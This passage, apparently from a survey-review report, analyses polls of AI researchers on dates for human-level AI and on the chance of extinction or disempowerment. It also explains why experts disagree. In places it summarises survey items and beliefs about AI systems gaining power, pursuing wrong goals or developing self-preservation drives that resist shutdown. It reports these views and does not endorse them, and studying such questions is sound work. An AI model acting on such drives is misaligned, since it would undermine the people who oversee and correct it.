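and the published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It can differ from the date that a typical respondent would name. Suppose a fifth of the respondents answer "never". In 2023 the team entered such answers as 100 million years, so these people add practically nothing to the average in this century, and the other four fifths must reach 62.5% between them before the combined curve reaches 50%.

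### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts asks about two milestones: HLMI, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour, when they could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, so a machine would count even if nobody had yet put it to use.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
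|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The difference from Grace and colleagues' date looks like rounding, since they also describe that forecast as 37 years away.

The forecast date for HLMI changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart and fell on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The wider pool of researchers in 2023 does not explain the change, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Individual forecasts vary enormously. The combined 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

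The dates for the two milestones ought to be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are more than half a century apart. One difference between the questions is that, before dating full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to give a later date. Another difference is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

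The second wording effect comes from the two ways of asking for a date. In 2023, researchers who were asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Researchers were assigned to the two groups at random, so the wording must have caused nearly all of the difference. Perhaps asking for the year with even odds encourages people to assume that it is reasonably near, whereas asking for the chance within ten or twenty years allows them to stay cautious at every date.

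Those 17 years are more than the 13 by which the forecast moved from 2022 to 2023. The shift is still real, and more trustworthy than any single date, because the team combined both wordings in both rounds, and even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer from 2022.

As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, fairly close to the direct forecast for HLMI (24 years) and far from the one for full automation (93 years). This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, but each projection covers only one area, and a machine that matches people at translation may still be unable to do other work, such as wiring a house.

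Many arguments about existential risk concern what comes after human-level AI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance that it would exist within thirty. Someone who accepted the 2023 medians would expect superintelligence to arrive long after HLMI, but would allow that it might follow very quickly.

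The December 2024 survey round produced dates of both 2042 and 2098 for human-level AI, so people who consider it distant and people who disagree can both cite the survey.

### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts has four questions about the danger. It asks every respondent to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. It then asks each respondent one of three more direct questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

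| Question in October 2023 | Time limit | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad effect | None | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | None | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | 51% |

The medians in the second and last rows cannot both be right. Human failure to control an AI system is only one of the ways AI might end humanity, so it should have the lower median, but it has the higher one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves. But the comparison suggests that describing a particular route to disaster makes disaster seem more likely, and that differences of a few percentage points mean little.

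The 100-year limit made surprisingly little difference to the answers. Either the respondents think most of the risk falls within a century, or they did not think hard about the time limit. None of the four questions was about when the catastrophe would happen. The extinction figure and the HLMI date come from separate questions, so combining them into "a 10% chance of extinction by 2042" would produce a forecast that the respondents did not make.

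Researchers' estimates of the danger have not risen as their forecasts for HLMI have moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad effect fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, and the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports a median of 10% on the general question about extinction or disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%, up from about 16%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

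A doubled median sounds dramatic beside a mean that hardly moved. A small invented sample shows how both can happen. Nine researchers give these estimates, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 2, **5**, 10, 15, 40, 70

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 16%, the total of 144 divided by nine. Two people supply 110 of those 144 points, so the mean is more than three times the median even though seven of the nine put the risk at 15% or less. If the researcher in the middle changed her answer from 5% to 10%, the median would double, but the mean would rise only to 16.6%.

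Something similar probably happened between the two rounds. People prefer round numbers, so few choose 7% or 8%. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question gave at least 10%, so it was enough for a few people in every hundred to change their minds to raise the median from 5% to 10%. The rise is real, but much smaller than the doubling of the median suggests.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents also rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking action to gain power, which is part of the usual story about loss of control, was the only trait with a median rating below "even chance".

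### Surveys of other groups and other outcomes

Grace and colleagues report much lower figures from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The 88 superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts gave 3%, specialists in nuclear and biological risk 2%, and general experts on existential risk 4.75%.

The AI experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but few AI experts took part in the tournament. Its organisers measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the answers at random to see how much the median varies. The 95% interval is 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The tournament asked only about extinction by a set date, whereas AI Impacts also counts disempowerment.

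Earlier polls of researchers used different wordings. In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers answered the question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 36% figure doesn't show how likely they thought such a catastrophe was, since a person can find something plausible at 1% or at 50%.

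The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now polls a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, reports that the panel's median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, yet the panel expected AGI later than AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 had expected HLMI.

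The superforecasters of 2026 gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, although the superforecasters of 2022 had been far less worried than experts about extinction. The two groups of superforecasters may not be the same people, but the pattern fits the AI Impacts results in which people with shorter timelines were not more worried.

Because no objective test for AGI exists, asking what a panel will agree on gives the question a definite answer. But readers can mistake the predicted share of panellists for the probability of the event. For one such question, the institute first reported an average of 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, which a comment under *Introducing LEAP* describes, it restored the original wording, which said that the average expert expected 23% of the panellists to say that the state of AI most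 closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that opinions would split 23 to 77 would answer 23% whatever she thought of the scenario.

In late spring 2026 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of the world's people. A Bloomberg article, reprinted in Greek by Insider.gr, calls these polls the best attempt its writer knows of to forecast the danger. The article concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high. However, the panel was asked about a disaster that most of humanity could survive.

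The Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, run through the MIT AI Risk Initiative, has the lowest threshold and the shortest period of the surveys. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) describes the study's result as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless people introduce more safeguards. That single figure hides the fact that the panel gave each of 18 separate risks at least a 10% chance. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. They are far from independent, because a single cyberattack could count under several headings, so the combined probability would be lower, though it could still be well above 10%.

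At the high end, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25% in a February 2026 poll. Because of who enters that field, their answer does not represent AI researchers as a whole. It may be the best informed of the figures or the most biased, and we cannot determine which from the poll alone.

| Survey | Date of the answers | Outcome | Period | Median or finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
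| Tournament, AI experts | June–October 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion lost | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Averaging such figures into one expert estimate would be meaningless because they are probabilities of different events. One person could consistently put extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, extinction or disempowerment at any time at 5%, and a disaster with a million deaths in the next five years at 20%. The average of her answers, 8.5%, is not her estimate for any of these events. Averaging across surveys has the same problem, and it also mixes groups of very different sizes whose members had seen different AI systems when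 they answered.

The newest poll suggests that researchers' answers depend a lot on when they are asked. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), in Romanian, reports that the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of those surveyed, 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and only 4% thought it impossible. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a third found it somewhat plausible.

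The sample is small, and Cybernews ran the survey in the weeks after the September warnings, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. About 66% thought AGI was here or at most five years away, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views, perhaps because they expected the breakthrough soon. The institute's panel had given a much later median date, 2050, a few months earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from Cybernews's lower standard for AGI.

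### How far to trust the answers

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys first object to their funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2023 round, also fund work on reducing AI risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money went to respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but it does not address the milder worry that authors and funders who share an outlook will also share blind spots when they choose the questions. The better defence against that worry is that the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so sceptics can rework the results.

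Non-response is a more serious problem, because 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the estimates would be too high. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

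AI Impacts has a stronger argument that activists did not skew the results. In 2023, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and activists cannot have produced that number. Activists could not have dominated the full sample either, since only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the subject.

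The remaining concern is researchers who ignored the survey because they found the question silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. Suppose that figure is right and that all of them would have put the risk at zero. Of every 100 researchers contacted in 2023, 15 took part, so about 8.5 would have declined for this reason. If the other non-respondents think like the participants, the true median is the 45th percentile of the published answers, which was 5%, the same as the published median.

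For December 2024, which had a 10% response rate, the same calculation again puts the adjusted median at the 45th percentile of responses. But 49% of respondents gave less than 10%, so the adjusted median would be below 10%. The rise to 10% is therefore more fragile than the older finding of at least 5%.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner and saw a higher risk, so a perfectly balanced sample might show slightly more concern. Women also responded less often and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the population that AI Impacts surveys.

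The sample probably contains too few staff from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts acknowledges this shortage, which arises because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws names. The shortage probably affects the HLMI date most. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Adding more company researchers might bring the date forward, though they may not share their employers' optimism. Their effect on the extinction figure is harder to guess. In 2023, the median answer was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents.

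Some respondents may write "5%" just to mean "very unlikely". In an extreme case, the tournament's organisers found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when the question came with examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and Grace and colleagues point out that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which is evidence against the idea that careful thought would lower the 5%. But people who already fear AI also think about it more, so this does not settle the matter. AI Impacts could test whether the same examples lower researchers' estimates by giving them to half of its next sample.

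Finally, nobody has a track record of predicting AGI or human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this as the most important weakness of expert surveys, and adds that the field may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can do. It also cites a 2025 survey of the institute's panel to show how far experts differ. The experts estimated the chance that AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

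Formal models have not narrowed the range either. Grace and colleagues list several that estimate when transformative or general AI will arrive, with median dates from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. Forecasters who rely on judgment have mostly given earlier dates, and have kept revising them. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

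Repeated revision in one direction is a sign of error. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, because her forecast would already include any change she could foresee. The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier three times in a row. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

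The record is more mixed on particular tasks. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and researchers gave later dates in 2023 for 15 of them and earlier dates for 3, so in 2016 they had often expected too much. Between 2022 and 2023 they moved 21 of 32 tasks earlier, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. The evidence that experts underestimate AI therefore comes mainly from the last few years. It supports treating 2042 and 2050 as more likely too late than too early, but it can't be used to judge estimates of the chance of extinction, for which there are no earlier results to compare.

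Grace argues more narrowly that, whether or not the respondents forecast well, the extinction figures disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

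## Which risks researchers put first, and why they disagree

The AI Impacts surveys measure how likely researchers think extinction is, but not how it ranks among their other worries. When a team at University College London asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The apparent contradiction with a median extinction estimate of 5% or 10% comes mostly from asking different questions, but researchers also disagree about what kind of thing AI is and whether people can control it.

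### The London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found respondents for *What are AI researchers worried about?* through arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. The team collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on general AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They emailed a random 99,516 of the articles' 165,226 authors, without offering payment. Researchers answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024, about 20 months before the paper appeared.

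Of the 7,595 people who started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, but the analysed responses come from only 4.3% of the people contacted, which leaves a lot of room for self-selection, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge.

This method reaches a wider group than the AI Impacts surveys, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. A quarter of the respondents worked in the United States and the rest in 91 other countries, but all had to answer in English.

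The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 answers in the respondents' own words. The team sorted these into categories, or codes.

| Code | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
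| Impact on jobs | Replacement of human labour | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Nothing | The respondent says that AI causes them no concern | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

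Existential risk ranked sixteenth, behind hype (5.1%) and privacy (4.0%). About 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey.

### What the 3% figure can and cannot show

The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software and finding the results unhelpful. One researcher grouped a tenth of the answers into 65 codes, which the team discussed and cut to 51 before coding the rest. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

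Each answer could receive up to three codes, and the published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes. The 3.4% is therefore the share of answers that mention existential risk, sometimes alongside another worry, and not exactly the share of researchers who put it first.

A bigger difficulty is that the team counted similar fears separately. Four of the codes concern AI itself: existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment. Their shares add up to 10.4%, but some answers may have more than one of these codes. If every answer in the three smaller groups also belonged to the largest, only 4.0% of answers would express any of these fears.

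The small overlap between codes elsewhere in the data suggests that the true share is near the top of that range. The four codes about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. If the codes for fears about AI itself overlap to the same degree, those fears would appear in a little under 10% of answers. That is almost three times the headline figure and close to the share for malicious use, the largest single code, but far below the 25% for human use as a whole.

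Even this larger group is an imperfect count of people who fear extinction. One answer coded as "alignment and control" was about using AI that may not share our interests to make high-stakes decisions, which could describe a badly designed medical system. The count may also miss people, because some answers under other codes may refer to existential risk. Karanam notes that few respondents who mentioned misuse gave a specific case, so "bad actors" could mean people who make deepfakes or people who engineer a pandemic. One respondent who was more specific worried about people deploying far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a superintelligent AI going rogue.

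The survey is good evidence that extinction was not the first worry that came to mind for most published researchers in mid-2024. It doesn't show that the other 97% dismissed the danger, because nobody asked them how likely or serious they thought it was.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase. But 51% of the researchers they surveyed agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had a modest definition in mind. Still, a researcher can expect machines to match human intelligence and worry most about criminals using them, without seeing the technology as normal.

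### Rating eleven dangers instead of naming one

In October 2023, AI Impacts showed 1,345 researchers eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 results, and Portfolio reports the results for December 2024. Each share below is the proportion of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

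| Scenario | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
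| Two scenarios in which AI itself has the wrong goals | Over 30% each | 46% and 43% |

In one of the last two scenarios, a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe. In the other, such systems gain power and reduce people's role in decisions.

Harm that people do with AI ranks first in this survey, as it does in London. But more than 40% of researchers thought each wrong-goals scenario deserved at least substantial concern, whereas only about 3% of the London answers, five months earlier, mentioned existential risk. The question format probably explains much of this difference. Researchers rating a list could be seriously concerned about all eleven scenarios, but the London question asked for only one worry. Both formats have weaknesses, because a list can prompt concerns that people rarely think about, and an open question records only what comes to mind first. Grace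 and colleagues also could not tell whether a high rating meant a scenario seemed likely, disastrous or both.

Specialists spread their concern widely too. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that in late 2025, members of Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel chose their top three concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of members, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities tied for fourth, with 21.6% each. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern drew only about twice as many votes as expected by chance.

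The warnings of September 2026 do not seem to have changed researchers' ranking of the risks much. According to Playtech, most of the 103 researchers Cybernews polled that October saw the major risks in how people might use AI and how its spread could affect society. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. A researcher can favour a slowdown without putting rogue AI first, since slower development would also give people more time to deal with misuse.

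### An important problem, but no more valuable to work on today

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about an argument for worrying about advanced AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, traces the argument to an online essay by Stuart Russell. Respondents read a summary saying that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list could do so by rejecting patients. A more capable system has more ways to follow an instruction while defeating its purpose.

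In 2023, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. While 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. The pattern was the same in 2022, although researchers in both years rated the problem more important, urgent and difficult than they had in 2016.

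These answers are consistent, because the value of working on a problem depends partly on how much progress the work is likely to make. If one problem matters twice as much as another but a year's work on it achieves half as much, the two are equally good uses of a year. Respondents may have reasoned this way, since most thought Russell's problem unusually hard. Or they may have thought nobody could make progress until more advanced systems existed. AI Impacts did not ask for their reasons, so we cannot tell.

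Respondents were not dismissing the problem when they rated it no more valuable than others. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. Portfolio reports 72% for December 2024. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so a researcher who worried only about biased hiring software could support it. Broad support for more safety research is therefore weak evidence of how much of that effort researchers think should go to Russell's problem.

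### How a 10% chance and a 3% share can both be right

The median probability that researchers give to extinction and the share who name it as their top worry measure different things, and neither limits the other. If all researchers gave extinction a 10% chance but worried most about misinformation, the median would be 10% and the share would be zero. If 3% of researchers were certain of extinction and named it as their top worry, while the rest thought it impossible, the share would be 3% and the median would be zero.

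In December 2024, 26% of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 25% chance. At most 10.4% of the London answers expressed a fear about AI itself. If the two groups of researchers think alike, at least 15% gave those outcomes at least a 25% chance but named something else as their greatest worry.

A one-in-four chance of extinction equals about two billion expected deaths, a quarter of the world's population. Someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would hardly put fake videos above such a risk.

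These researchers may not rank dangers that way. "Worries" is in the present tense, and misinformation already exists, whereas the main AI Impacts question sets no time limit. Some may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment, which does not have to kill anyone, and the London coders could have classified that worry as concentration of power. Others may have meant a man-made catastrophe when they wrote "misuse". Some may also give 25% to mean that something could happen, and would not bet on it at those odds.

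O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. This is a reasonable criticism of the medians, but AI Impacts also publishes the spread of answers, which is very wide. A survey that asked the same people both for a probability and for the risk they put first would show how many of those who give high probabilities name extinction first. Follow-up questions could show why the others do not.

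### A tool to control or an agent with its own goals

Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement in a survey published in 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part, apparently in 2024. They rated nine statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Field found that respondents' beliefs tend to cluster into two views. On the first view, AI is a tool that people can control. Its supporters say that future systems will have no goals of their own (37% of respondents agreed), that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (35%), and that others overstate catastrophic risks (43%). On the second view, AI is an agent that may escape control. Its supporters expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%) and think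 that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%). People who wanted AGI soon tended to see AI as a tool.

Another of the nine statements was that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% must have agreed with both. Those respondents apparently thought AI could cause a catastrophe before AGI arrives, or did not notice a tension between their answers.

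Many researchers could hold some beliefs from each group, so the two groups of beliefs are not two camps of people. Field linked beliefs that had a correlation of at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

In a 2025 study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group among 2,352 AI scientists, at 40.9%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were labelled ambiguous, 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Only 21.2% of the public were ambivalent.

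In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. Public arguments between optimists and pessimists therefore leave out the many researchers who expect AI to be powerful and don't know whether the result will be good.

Researchers also disagree about whether AGI is coming at all, and in the London data their views on this are related to their worries. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Only 2% of the first group worried about hype, compared with 10% of the second. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that such differences don't establish a cause, though it makes sense that people who don't expect AGI seldom worry about losing control of it.

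Expecting AGI is not enough to make someone put extinction first, since about 95% of the people who thought it inevitable named something else. This group was also more likely than other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Field's two groups of beliefs may explain why some people who expect AGI want to hurry, because they regard it as a tool, while others are afraid, because they expect an agent beyond human control.

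In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reported in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods could lead to AGI. These answers are about how AGI might be built and bear indirectly on when it might arrive. A researcher who expects AGI to need a new idea can still think that people could not control it.

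In the AAAI survey, 77% of members gave higher priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursuing AGI directly. People who fear AGI and people who think it is a distraction could both hold that preference.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that some researchers doubt the danger more because they haven't read the arguments for it than because they disagree with them. Of the 111 respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument about self-preservation, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but its results show that 21% knew at least a fair amount about it.)

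People who knew these terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was weak elsewhere. Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

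The correlation may not reflect an effect of knowledge, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample also included eight to ten safety researchers, who use these terms in their work and almost all reject the idea that the risks are overstated. The averages that Field reports imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with that idea, which is stronger than the correlation for knowledge. These few researchers could therefore account for much of that weaker correlation. Field could check by repeating the calculation without them.

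Field also tested the explanation more directly with a small experiment. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One text was by Russell, one was an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one was a vivid account of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested the effect of a few minutes of reading, which teaches people far less than they would need to know a field.

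Larger surveys give further reasons for doubt. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median 5% chance of extinction, so inexperience with the subject does not produce an estimate near zero. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), based on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, found that respondents were moderately familiar with AI safety on average and that 68% wanted it prioritized more. But that survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and faithful to their operators' intentions, so its respondents may have known no more about loss of control than Field's did.

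Many researchers think that the people worried about future AI risks are the ones who misunderstand AI research. When AI Impacts asked 671 researchers in 2023 how far such misunderstanding explains people's concerns, some 44% said "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Field's data also give this view a little support, because the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. Neither side has shown that teaching its opponents more would change their minds.

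Selection better explains the gap between specialists and other researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard audience who answered a version of the AI Impacts question more than two years after the 2023 survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. Slightly different wording and two years of AI progress may account for part of that, but the obvious difference is that these people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, just as safety researchers have chosen to make it their career.

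They also tend to know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the community a small world and mentions that two of its most alarmed members, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, are married. Similar warnings from several people in such a circle are weaker evidence than they would be from strangers who reached the same conclusion separately.

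Selection into the field doesn't show that the specialists are wrong. People who join a flood-defence agency probably worried about floods before they applied, but they may still be right about the flood risk. Selection also can't explain why researchers outside the safety community disagree so much with each other.

### Evidence that only some researchers can see

One of the main technical disagreements is whether AI will speed up its own development. AI Impacts asked researchers in its surveys about the argument for an "intelligence explosion". According to this argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI will speed up the next, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely to be broadly correct and 50% thought it unlikely. The median answer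 in 2023 was an "even chance".

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers chose a small group of prominent people, so that proportion cannot be generalised to the field. Academics in the group were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff of the leading AI companies.

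Staff of the leading companies work closest to the strongest systems, yet in these interviews they had fewer doubts about explosive growth. Sociologists might have expected the opposite. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who work most closely with a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, and they think their own survey supports this. The London survey can't resolve the question because it compared universities with firms of every kind. Karanam reports that about 3% in each group named existential risk.

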